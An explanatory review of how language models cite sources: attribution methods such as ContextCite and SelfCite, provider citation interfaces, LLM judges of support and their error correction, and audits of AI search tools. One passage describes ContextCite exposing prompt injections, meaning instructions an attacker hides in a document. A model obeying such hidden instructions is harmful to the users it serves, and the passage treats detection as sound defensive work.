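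1. Split the documents into sentences, and keep the statement that the model has already written.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences. Each has an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the same statement from what is left. The model doesn't need to write a new answer.
4. Repeat this with other random selections, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Find a weight for each sentence, so that adding up the weights of the sentences that stayed predicts the result as closely as possible.

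The formula for the last step is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, and v is 1 for a sentence that was kept and 0 for one that was removed. Each w is a sentence's weight, which serves as its score, and b is the predicted value when every sentence is removed. The left side converts the probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, as a sum of weights can. If keeping a sentence raises the probability from 10% to 90%, the left side goes from about −2.2 to 2.2, so the sentence's weight is about 4.4. An irrelevant sentence has a weight near zero.

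In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the input had 98 sentences and the researchers made only 32 random selections, which would normally be too few to find 98 weights. ContextCite uses LASSO, a method that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. The penalty is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the one in this example depended mainly on two.

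Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions and summarized news. Removing the sentences with the highest scores generally lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those picked by other methods, such as similarity of meaning or the model's internal attention. The scores also helped expose prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document. The hidden instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

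The scores reflect what a statement depended on, not whether it is true. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly, which helps find the cause of the error but is misleading as a citation. If the model answered from memory, no sentence should score highly. When two articles report the same fact, removing one changes little because the other remains, and a simple sum describes that situation badly.

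The method also takes a lot of computation, since the model must process the remaining text again for each random selection. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. But it can help a model that cites badly. On LongBench-Cite, Zhang and colleagues' test of citations for long documents, Llama-3.1-8B had a citation F1 of 19.7 when it wrote its own citations. When Chuang and colleagues used ContextCite to choose the model's citations, its F1 was 64.3 with 32 selections and 68.9 with 256.

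### Training a model to cite

Small models can also learn to cite well. The main difficulty is getting enough examples, because long documents take people a long time to annotate. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 make the examples instead. It wrote a question about a document and answered it without citations. A search program then found passages that matched each sentence of the answer. GLM-4 marked the passages that supported the sentence, then narrowed the citations to individual sentences within them. The researchers discarded answers in which fewer than 20% of the statements had citations, since these answers had probably come from memory.

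This produced 44,600 examples, which the researchers used to train two open models to write and cite in one pass. One of them, LongCite-8B, reached a citation F1 of 72.0, compared with 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65.6 for GPT-4o, and 65.8 for the process that had created its training examples. It scored 71.7 for correctness, while a model trained on the same questions and answers without the citations scored 67.6, so citing while writing does not always make answers less correct. After reading some of the answers, the researchers thought that writing sentence numbers helped the model keep track of which parts of a document it had already used.

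SelfCite continues from LongCite-8B and needs no annotated citations for its own training. Chuang and colleagues gave the model a reward for each citation, based on the same idea of removing text:

reward = log p(statement, given only the cited text) − log p(statement, given everything except the cited text)

The first term is high if the cited text is enough for the model to produce the statement, and the second is low if the model can't do so without that text. A good citation therefore has a high reward. If the model can already produce the statement from memory, both probabilities stay high, so the reward is close to zero and gives little guidance on what to cite.

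For each statement, the model generated ten lists of citations, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. They then trained the model on about 2,000 answers to prefer the selected lists to its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without comparing lists and 79.1 when it compared them.

The winning lists were slightly longer than the originals, so the model could learn simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter lists during training. Without this step, citations grew by almost half and precision on one set of questions fell from 82.3% to 62.9%.

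SelfCite's reward measures whether the cited text influenced the statement, but in the test, GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported the statement. The gains therefore show better support but don't establish how often the citations are faithful.

### What developers' interfaces return

Most developers call a commercial service instead of training a model to cite. The service returns an answer with data about its sources, and the format of that data determines how much a reader can check.

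Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to its interface for documents, gives the most detail about the source. Claude receives each document split into sentences, or into sections chosen by the developer. It writes the location of the supporting passages in a compact internal format, and software uses that location to copy the text from the document. The answer comes back in blocks, each with a list of cited passages. The list gives character positions for passages from plain text and page numbers for those from PDFs.

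OpenAI's web search returns the title and URL of each cited page, and the start and end positions in the answer where the source was used. For uploaded files, OpenAI returns the file name and the point in the answer where the citation belongs.

Google returns a list of sources and a separate list that connects parts of the answer to them. In a Google example about the 2024 European football championship, the first 85 characters of the answer link to an Al Jazeera page, and the next part links to both Al Jazeera and UEFA. Google Cloud also returns the search queries. A developer could display these when the answer says that nothing was found, since readers would have little other evidence of the search.

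| Interface | Part of the answer | Part of the source | Copies the source passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, documents | A block of text | Characters, pages or blocks | Yes |
| OpenAI, web search | A range of characters | A whole page | No |
| OpenAI, files | A single position | A whole file | No |
| Google, web search | A range of characters | One or more whole pages | No |

Anthropic's *Citations* offers the clearest guarantee, promising "valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also says the feature will not cite a document or location the developer didn't supply. This rules out fabricated references in the citation data, but a valid pointer can still lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim. Claude might also mention an invented work in the answer itself.

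The other two companies describe the link in stronger terms than their data can prove. OpenAI defines a web citation as a resource "used to generate a model response", which would make it faithful, and Google Cloud calls its sources "supporting references". A page address and a range of characters can't establish that the model used the source or that the source supports the text. The reader also has to search the whole page for the relevant passage before judging it.

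Citations can also be missing. If a developer tells Claude to return only JSON, the answer may have few citations or none. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per value, then using software to check that every line has a value and a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee either. Scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited.

In 2025, Chuang and colleagues tested an early version of the Anthropic interface with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its citation F1 was 81.3, slightly above SelfCite's 79.1. But it failed to split Chinese text properly and cited passages of about 800 tokens until the researchers split the text themselves. Developers working in other languages should check a few returned passages before relying on the feature.

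### Citing while writing compared with citing afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations while generating text with adding them afterward, using four datasets. ALCE contains general questions with short documents, and LongBench-Cite contains general questions with long ones. REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER contains factual claims to verify. Every method but one used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

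Saxena and colleagues tested plain prompting, a specially trained model, ordinary retrieval, and a more elaborate retrieval-based method, both for citing while writing and for citing afterwards. The elaborate method had the model reason step by step when citing while writing. When citing afterwards, it searched for evidence repeatedly and verified each citation. Their main score, "citation correctness", is a citation F1 and doesn't measure whether the answer is true. They define coverage as the share of expected citations that appear in the response.

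| Dataset | Method | While writing: F1 | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: F1 | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Ordinary retrieval | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| ALCE | Elaborate | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | Ordinary retrieval | 17% | 58% | 9% | 78% |
| LongBench-Cite | Elaborate | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS | Ordinary retrieval | 28% | 80% | 27% | 81% |
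| REASONS | Elaborate | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER | Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| FEVER | Elaborate | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

The paper's most striking contrast is on FEVER. Citing while writing reached 94%, with 27% coverage and 100% precision. Citing afterwards reached 75% (76.6% in the results table), with 74% coverage and 83% precision. Citing afterwards therefore seems to produce more citations, but less reliable ones.

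But those figures compare two very different methods. When both use ordinary retrieval, the gap on FEVER narrows, with citing while writing at 77% and 70% and citing afterwards at 67% and 75%. In this comparison, citing afterwards still had higher coverage on all four datasets, though by only one point on REASONS. Citing while writing had a clearly better F1 on two of them.

Two people also checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when citations were written along with the text. Citations that were invented or came from outside the collection appeared in 37% of responses with citations added afterwards and 41% of the others. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work, and citing while writing for strict verification of single claims.

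Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The definitions of coverage and citation recall are almost identical, yet the elaborate method for citing while writing had 27% coverage and 88% recall on FEVER. On ALCE, plain prompting for citing afterwards scored 88% without retrieval and 34% with it. That conflicts with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most, although the other results mostly agree with it. On FEVER, for example, adding retrieval raised the F1 of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

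The percentages are unlikely to carry over to current large models. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, cites poorly even when it has the right document. Its F1 on LongBench-Cite was 19.7, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o. Much of what Saxena and colleagues measured may therefore be a small model's difficulty with the format, which probably hurts most when the model must answer and cite at the same time.

The ranking may not hold for other models either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of GLM-4, citing while writing produced better citations than going back through the whole document afterwards, and about as good as those from the best method of adding them later. It is safer to conclude that retrieval is valuable, because a model of any size can only cite a source it has been given. To choose between citing while writing and citing afterwards for a current model, a developer would have to test both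 on the product's own questions.

### How long a cited passage should be

Every method requires deciding how much source text each citation covers. A single sentence is quick to read, but it may depend on the sentences around it. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's answer about the family of a man named Alberic III. The model cited the sentence that names him, but the relationship in its answer was stated in the next two sentences. When the three sentences were grouped into one passage, the citation supported the answer.

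Wang and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 585 questions about long documents. Every model saw the whole document, and only the size of the numbered passages changed, from 1 to 32 sentences. Longer passages contain more evidence, so the researchers compared statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

The best size was larger than the smallest one available in all 16 comparisons, and it was four or eight sentences in 12 of them. Compared with the smallest size, it raised citation F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. Answer correctness hardly changed.

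The best size depended on the task. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was four sentences on questions that combine facts from different places and 16 on summaries of government reports, where the evidence comes in long stretches. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose one size for each type of task. On the other half, F1 was 16% to 30% higher with these sizes than with single sentences.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring. A passage counts as relevant for precision if any sentence in it is relevant, which is more likely for longer passages. Recall doesn't have this bias, and it usually peaked before the largest passage size. That is good evidence that a passage can be too long, but it doesn't show how much of the gain over single sentences is real.

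Comparing by total length also has a weakness, because statements that cite the same amount of text may differ in difficulty. To cite eight sentences, a model must choose eight single-sentence passages, which it may do mainly for difficult claims, but only one eight-sentence passage, which it may do for any claim.

It is unclear which size of passage is easiest for people to check. In the range of 8 to 15 cited sentences, models that could cite only single sentences cited about nine scattered ones for each statement, and only 30% to 39% were relevant. The researchers who graded a sample by hand felt that they often had to read the text surrounding very short passages and search through very long ones, but they didn't time themselves. A sensible compromise is to cite a paragraph and highlight its most important sentence. Anthropic's interface would allow this, since developers can supply each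 paragraph as a separate block.

### Which method suits which use

Citing while writing is the natural choice for a chatbot that answers from a search while the user waits, because it needs only one pass and current interfaces already support it. Software should still reject any citation number that doesn't match a supplied passage, and show the passage next to the claim. Thomson Reuters, which uses Claude in an assistant for lawyers, told Anthropic that it had found its own citation system hard to build and maintain, so using an existing interface can save a lot of work.

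Adding citations after writing suits text that already exists, such as a report that a person wrote or a model drafted from memory. The system should search with neutral questions so it can find evidence against the draft as well as for it. It must also be allowed to correct or delete claims. If it can only add links, it will look for the page that best matches a sentence even when the sentence is wrong.

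Selecting quotations first works best when the exact wording matters, as in a contract, a statute or drug instructions. It works poorly for a broad summary, because the answer can't include anything the selection missed. With any method, an answer that relies on finding no evidence needs to describe the search.

ContextCite is more useful to developers than to ordinary readers. Developers can use it to find which sentence led to a wrong answer, to check whether a document contains a hidden instruction, or to provide citations for a small open model that can't write its own. If that model has to answer many questions, training it to cite, as in LongCite or SelfCite, will probably take less computation overall than repeating dozens of calculations for every answer.

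## Checking whether a source supports a claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim means comparing the two, even when the link works or the quotation is exact. Evaluators usually use an LLM judge to do this for hundreds of claims at a time. The percentage of supported claims they publish depends on how they split the answer into claims, what they accept as support and how often the judge is wrong.

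### The steps of a check

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" might become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released".
2. Pair each claim with its citations. If one number at the end of a sentence covers three claims, pair it with all three.
3. Fetch the cited text and save a dated copy.
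4. Have a person or an LLM judge decide whether the text supports the claim.
5. Add up the verdicts, and report how many claims had no citation or had a source that wouldn't open.

Errors can enter at the first step, when an answer is split into claims. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, the set of tests for cited answers, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. (This is a different Gao from the one behind RARR.) For one test, they had an OpenAI model split reference answers into claims, then checked 120 of the claims by hand. Eight were irrelevant to the question or didn't match the answer.

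The last step can change the result even more. For example, the small research agent's 58% support rate in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* covers only claims that had a citation. About 54% of the sentences in the agent's reports had none. If every sentence needed a citation, the support rate would be only about 27%.

### What counts as support

The usual standard is "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues developed at Google in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A claim meets it if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to this source, [claim]". The reader must first be able to understand the claim without the rest of the conversation. "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails this condition because the date is missing.

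A source can support a claim without stating it outright. One passage in the paper gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. This supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, though the reader has to subtract. Other cases are less clear. A page that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy and assumes that the claim is about the cinema versions.

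Nothing in the standard requires the source to be right. Whether it deserves trust is a separate judgement.

Rashkin and colleagues asked trained annotators to apply the standard in two stages. The annotators first read the model's text without the source and said whether they could understand it, because a reader who has seen the source can fill in gaps without noticing. They then read the source and decided whether it supported everything in the text. Misleading wording, missing context and slightly altered details all counted as failures.

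Five annotators judged each item, and any two of them agreed on whether the source supported the claim 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed with two of the paper's authors less often, 86% of the time on news summaries and 78% on conversational answers. The authors were stricter. For example, when an answer named John Mayer and the source contained only "mayer", the annotators accepted it and the authors did not. An LLM judge that agrees with a human label 90% of the time may therefore do about as well as another person would.

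With practice, the annotators needed about 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary. At 73 seconds per answer, five people checking 1,000 answers each would need about 100 hours in total, which is why LLM judges are appealing.

### Yes-or-no and graded verdicts

Rashkin and colleagues asked for a yes or a no to keep the task simple, and one unsupported detail was enough for a no. The verdicts are easy to add up, but they don't separate kinds of error that a developer needs to tell apart. A source that contradicts a claim suggests that the model misread it, while a source on another subject suggests that the model attached the wrong citation.

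*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) treated contradictions as a separate class, and every model it tested did badly on them. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) used four categories, and merged the three kinds of failure into one to compare its results with those of a yes-or-no judge. An evaluator can merge detailed verdicts later, but can't recover the details from a plain no. *AttributionBench* (2024), a collection of human verdicts from earlier studies, converted "partially support" into "not attributable", so a claim with one wrong digit counts the same as one that cites an unrelated page.

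Partial support is also hard to judge consistently. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT to detect partial support and got poor results. A practical compromise is to record whether the source fully supports, partly supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claim, then publish the share of claims with full support along with the breakdown.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues turned yes-or-no verdicts into the two scores that most later work uses. For a statement *s* and the set *C* of passages it cites, let φ(text, *s*) be 1 if the text supports *s* and 0 otherwise.

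- The statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all of *C* together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, the passage doesn't support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without any help.
- The citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

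Citation recall is the average over all statements, and citation precision is the average over all citations. Here is an invented answer from December 2018 with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited sources | Recall | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martín Vizcarra became president of Peru in March 2018 | A, a report of his swearing-in | 1 | A |
| He is a former governor of Moquegua | B, a biography, and C, a travel guide that never mentions him | 1 | B |
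| His predecessor resigned after less than two years in office | D, a report of the resignation that doesn't say when he took office | 0 | None |
| Peru's next presidential election is due in 2021 | E, an article about the 2016 election | 0 | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the five citations contribute, so precision is 40%. Neither score reflects the fact that all four statements are true.

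The same answer can also score differently depending on how the evaluator splits it into claims. D supports the claim that the predecessor resigned, but it gets no credit because it doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. If the evaluator splits that sentence into two claims and pairs D with both, three of five claims have support, so recall rises to 60%, and three of six pairings contribute, so precision rises to 50%.

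ALCE doesn't penalise two citations that each support the whole statement, since people often cite extra sources for important claims. But it can penalise useful citations that overlap. Suppose a statement gives the date and place of an event, and two of its sources contain only the date while a third contains only the place. Removing either of the first two leaves full support, so ALCE counts both as irrelevant, even though the statement needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalises some citations that give partial support. Human raters agreed with about 66% of its "irrelevant" labels.

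To apply these definitions automatically, they used an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Its labels matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision.

A system can easily score high on citation support without answering the question, so an evaluation should also measure correctness. When Gao and colleagues copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that page, citation recall and precision were both 98.7%. The copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, while ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4%.

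The scores also become less trustworthy once a system uses them to choose its answers. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and software kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Automatic recall rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. Some of the chosen answers had benefited from the automatic checker's mistakes. Developers who train or filter with one checker should use a different one to measure the result.

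Readers may also need to check what a paper means by terms such as "citation recall". *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* uses it for the share of an expected reading list that the agent cited, which does not measure whether the sources support the agent's claims.

### How reliable LLM judges are

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC compared eight judges. They started with a long report on 25 topics, from sourdough to black holes, and altered about 60% of its claims. Some edits changed a date or swapped cause and effect, and others linked to the wrong page. In one claim, they called a Taylor series a "finite sum" and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. Each judge then decided whether the source supported the claim in 624 claim-source pairs.

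The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of good citations a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Most judges caught altered claims well, with average detection rates from about 86% for the subtlest edits to nearly 100% for the most obvious. They rejected good citations more often than they accepted bad ones.

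Judges with similar overall scores can still give very different pictures of the same report. The published scores make it possible to work out the counts for these two:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Good citations rejected | 21 of 115 (18%) | 54 of 115 (47%) |
| Bad citations accepted | 71 of 509 (14%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |
| Citations reported as good | 26% | 12% |

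The correct figure, according to the reference labels, was 18%, so one judge made the report look better than it was and the other made it look worse.

These labels have limits. Six models, including two of the eight judges, proposed them, and a person then reviewed every one. Only 115 pairs passed, although roughly 250 contained unaltered claims, so more than half of the unaltered claims must have failed. Either the original report was badly cited or the labels are very strict. All the pairs also come from one report, which was written to be difficult.

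The choice of judge matters for ordinary output as well. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, collected cited answers to scientific questions from four open models, then ran five different checkers on them. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% on the same answers. They also tested the checkers on 208 claims about scientific papers that people had already labelled:

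| Checker | Good citations accepted | Bad citations caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers caught nearly all the bad citations but also rejected at least half of the good ones. None of the five checkers is a current large model, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform. When Goo and colleagues compared three of the checkers on 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. This disagreement still means that two papers' rates of unsupported citations can't be compared unless both used the same judge in the same way.

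A judge that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. *AttributionBench* was an early attempt to test this, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a range of smaller models, and Goo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the task is hard even for strong models. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) used its human verdicts to test eight automatic scorers that need less compute. The table shows results for three of them on the four question sets from *AttributionBench* and on a separate set, HAGRID. Each figure is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

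| Question set | Entailment model (MNLI) | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA, long answers | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID, long answers | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model, which does the same job as ALCE's checker, was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to useless on LFQA. The best scorer on LFQA was BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, because the entailment model came first again on HAGRID. LFQA's evidence passages are much longer than HAGRID's, which may be the reason, but the experiment can't confirm it. Choosing the scorer that did best on three of the *AttributionBench* sets was a poor way to pick one for the fourth.

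An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was more consistent than the automatic scorers, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets. But it cost about 100 times as much, and 15% of its replies contained no usable score.

In another test, Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two models agreed closely with each other (0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). They matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time on AttributedQA, but only 58% and 63% of the time on ExpertQA. Some of the ExpertQA labels may be doubtful, since every scorer did badly on that dataset. Even so, agreement between two LLM judges isn't evidence that both are right, because they may share mistakes.

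### Correcting a rate for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the rate it produces. Suppose the aim is to find the share of claims that are unsupported. The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly supported claims that it passes. (In a study that counts supported claims instead, the two terms swap places.)

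The flagged claims are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation. The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists have long used it to correct for imperfect tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models.

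If a judge flags 20% of claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, we can estimate the true rate of unsupported claims. It is (0.20 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.82, or about 14.6%. Among 1,000 claims, about 146 are unsupported, and the judge flags 132 of them. It also flags 68 of the 854 supported claims. About a third of its 200 flags are therefore false alarms, even though it judges more than 90% of claims correctly.

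This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when about 44% of claims are unsupported. Below that rate, it overestimates the share of unsupported claims, so good systems tend to look worse than they are. It underestimates the share when the rate is higher.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from claims that people have checked, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Say the judge has graded 1,000 claims, and people check another 200 chosen at random from the same system. Only about 29 of the 200 will be unsupported. The corrected rate is then 14.6%, give or take 5.6 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, so in this case the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than one that ignores the judge.

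A method called PPI++ makes better use of both:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all the claims − judge's rate in the sample)

The estimate starts from what people found in the 200 claims, then adjusts for whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of claims in that sample than in the other 1,000. The weight λ is chosen to minimize the uncertainty. In this example, the margin falls to about 3.7 points.

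Lee and colleagues show that the older formula has one advantage. It stays accurate even when the human-checked claims come from a different mix of answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These rates often change, though. DeBERTa-NLI passed only 25% of good citations in Goo and colleagues' labelled test, but flagged at most about 18% of the citations in the research answers. With those figures, the formula estimates the share of bad citations as (0.18 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.25 − 1), or about −260%. That is impossible, so the checker can't have been nearly as strict on the research answers as it was on the labelled claims.

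Sensitivity can shift just as much. Goo and colleagues set a cut-off that caught 90% of bad citations pointing to other passages from the same paper. The same cut-off caught only 37% of a harder kind, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. An evaluator who measures sensitivity on easy mistakes will underestimate how many hard ones get through.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answer. The test used exam questions rather than citations, but the correction formula is the same. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about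 eleven times larger. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and publishing the denominator with the result. If the denominator is close to zero, no formula can make the estimate reliable, and the evaluator needs a better judge or more human checks.

### What spoils a check

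A paywall can make a supported claim look unsupported. Leung and colleagues counted a link as accessible if the server returned the standard success code, and 98.4% of links passed. But a page that shows only a subscription notice can return the same code, and a judge that reads the notice will find no support for the claim. Software should therefore confirm that it retrieved the article's text. If it didn't, "could not check" is a more accurate verdict than "unsupported". If 70 out of 100 claims have support, 20 don't and 10 have sources that won't open, the evaluator can report that between 70% and 80% of the claims are supported.

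Pages also change. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, point out that a system can cite exactly the right passage from a document that someone later overwrites. An update can also add a fact that wasn't there when the model wrote its answer. The best protection is to save the page when the system cites it, because the page may have changed by the time someone checks the claim. For older answers, a web archive may have a version from about the right date.

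Missing context is harder to notice because the judge still returns a verdict. Goo and colleagues warn that keeping only the beginning of each passage makes the rate of unsupported citations several times higher. They instead moved a window across the whole passage so that support anywhere in it would count. In an internal test of their own company's product, Ozturk and Aydiner found that in 118 of 221 selected cases, the software had cut out the text containing the answer before the model could read it. The test concerned answering, but a judge that receives text the same way would have the same problem. Before blaming the model for a high failure rate, an evaluator should read a few rejected claims next to the exact text the judge received.

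Some claims need two sources together. If one page gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date, neither page alone shows that he was 25 when it came out. Leung and colleagues judged each claim-source pair separately, so this claim would fail against each page even though the two together fully support it. ALCE avoids the problem by giving the judge all the cited passages at once. It then needs more verdicts to find out which citations contribute, for a total of up to seven when a statement has three citations: one for all three together, one for each alone, and one for each pair.

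## Auditing the citations of a live service

The checks in the last section start with an answer and its sources. To audit a live service such as ChatGPT or Google Search, a researcher must first decide which questions to ask and whether to use the product or its programming interface. They must also decide how much of each cited page to read, which failures to count, and whether to score single claims or whole answers. These choices can change the result a great deal, even if every verdict is right.

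Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The passages quoted in its links support six of them, and text elsewhere on the same pages supports two more. One claim cites a page that won't open, and one has no citation. An auditor could report any of these figures:

| Text the auditor reads | Claims the auditor counts | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | Those with a source that opened | 8 of 8 (100%) |
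| Whole pages | All | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Quoted passages | Those with a source that opened | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Quoted passages | All | 6 of 10 (60%) |

If the auditor scores the answer as a whole, it passes in the first row and fails in the other three.

Readers can recalculate the rate if the auditor labels each kind of failure separately. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the LLM judge uses separate labels for missing citations, sources with too little text to decide, and contradictions. It then uses any other sources it has to judge whether the claim is true, but those sources can't change its verdict on the original citation.

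*DeepTRACE* audits search engines and research agents on eight measures. It builds one table of the sources each statement cites and another of the sources that support it. Comparing the two can reveal when a system found the right source for a claim but cited a different one.

### Four early audits

In early 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang at Stanford carried out one of the first large audits, reported in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat 1,450 questions, ranging from real Google searches to essay topics, and had people judge the citations. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity. The raters didn't judge whether the sentences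 were true, so a sentence that repeated its source's mistake counted as supported.

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a much narrower skill, identifying the article an excerpt came from. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), published in Columbia Journalism Review, researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

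The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

These are not error rates for AI search in general. Few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and a tool that does it badly might still cite good sources when answering ordinary questions. The test also included publishers that block some of the tools' crawlers, and the researchers ran each query only once. In their later news audit, Suzgun and colleagues asked ordinary questions, but they graded the answers and not the citations.

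In medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a citation-checking system described in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They tested seven models on 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. Some of the other models could not search and gave links from memory, so the 50% to 90% range includes both invented addresses and real pages that don't support the text. The researchers did not measure whether the medical advice was right.

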